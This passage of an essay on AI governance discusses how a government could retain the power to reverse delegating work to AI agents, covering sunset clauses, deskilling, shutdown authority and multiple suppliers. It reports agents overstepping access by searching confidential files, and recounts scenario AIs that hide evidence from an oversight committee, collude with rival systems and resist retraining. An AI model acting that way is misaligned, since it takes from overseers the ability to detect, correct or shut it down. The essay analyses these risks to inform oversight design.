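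The incidents were rare relative to the number of runs. If 100 organisations had one incident each across a billion runs in total, the rate was one in 10 million. At that rate, a government whose agents performed a million tasks a day would have an incident about every ten days. This estimate is rough because one organisation may have suffered several incidents, the review may have missed some, and a ministry would use models with stronger safeguards than those in the tests.

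None of the agents seems to have sought power, so these events do not directly support the race ending. The agents acted more like an overzealous official who searches confidential files to finish a report. A government can tolerate a few such officials if it finds out quickly, but here the developer took almost two months to notice, and the victim had not noticed at all.

### Keeping the power to take decisions back

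Suppose a benefits ministry lets AI agents decide its 2 million claims a year, work that 2,000 officers used to do. To take the function back, the ministry needs a legal opportunity to do so, people who know the work, someone who can switch the agents off, and a source of advice other than the agents.

The agents' authority could expire after, say, three years unless parliament votes to renew it, so supporters would have to make their case again with evidence from actual use. But legislatures tend to renew powers that officials have come to rely on. The US Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. If the ministry has dismissed its officers by the time of the vote, parliament can't realistically refuse to renew the agents' authority.

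The ministry therefore has to retain human skill, and people lose skills they do not use. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When doctors there worked without the AI, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed, but it suggests that deskilling can happen within months.

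One solution is to send a random 5% of claims to people. If each officer handled 1,000 claims, this would take 100 officers. They would stay in practice, train others in an emergency and give the ministry a human baseline for measuring the agents' errors. But their jobs would be the easiest to cut in every budget, since the agents could decide those claims faster and for almost nothing. An army would find it even harder to keep its slower human planners if it believed its rival had dismissed theirs.

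The authority to shut the agents down should belong to a body that neither uses nor sells them. In *AI 2027*, the government and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system, but in the race ending Agent-5 makes sure that the oversight committee never sees evidence that would make it act. An independent body would need its own auditors and records, because it could not act in time if it learned of a problem months later from the developer. Shutdown also becomes harder to justify once millions of people rely on the agents for their rent, because switching them off does immediate harm, while the danger of leaving them on may be uncertain. Regular rehearsals, in which staff run the office for a day without the agents, would keep the threat of shutdown believable, though a defence ministry might refuse to hold them for fear that an enemy would attack that day.

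Buying from several suppliers is already a precaution against hidden loyalties, and it would do more if each branch of the state had its own system. A court's AI would then be less likely to make the same mistake as the ministry AI whose work it was reviewing. But each branch will want the best model available, and a legislature with a weaker one may lose every argument with the executive. Competition between countries also works against this separation. In the slowdown ending, the president merges the leading American AI projects to stay ahead of China, which leaves the government with a single supplier. Even separate systems may not be enough, since in both endings systems built by enemies reach a private agreement with each other.

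Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps for similar reasons. Each limit means giving up something valuable, and the more is given up, the more people gain by evading the limit. A country that kept its limits could also lose ground to countries without any. This is a good reason to set limits by international agreement, as the verified slowdown would, but that requires cooperation between rivals, which is the hardest kind to get.

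A self-enforcing peace treaty conflicts with reversibility more directly. Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any later order or attempt at retraining, and if one government could change that priority, the other would have no reason to trust the system. A compromise would let the two governments alter the system only together and after a notice period, so that neither could escape its promise alone but they could correct a mistake that both recognised. Each government would need advisers independent of the system to recognise such a mistake, and in the race ending neither has any left.
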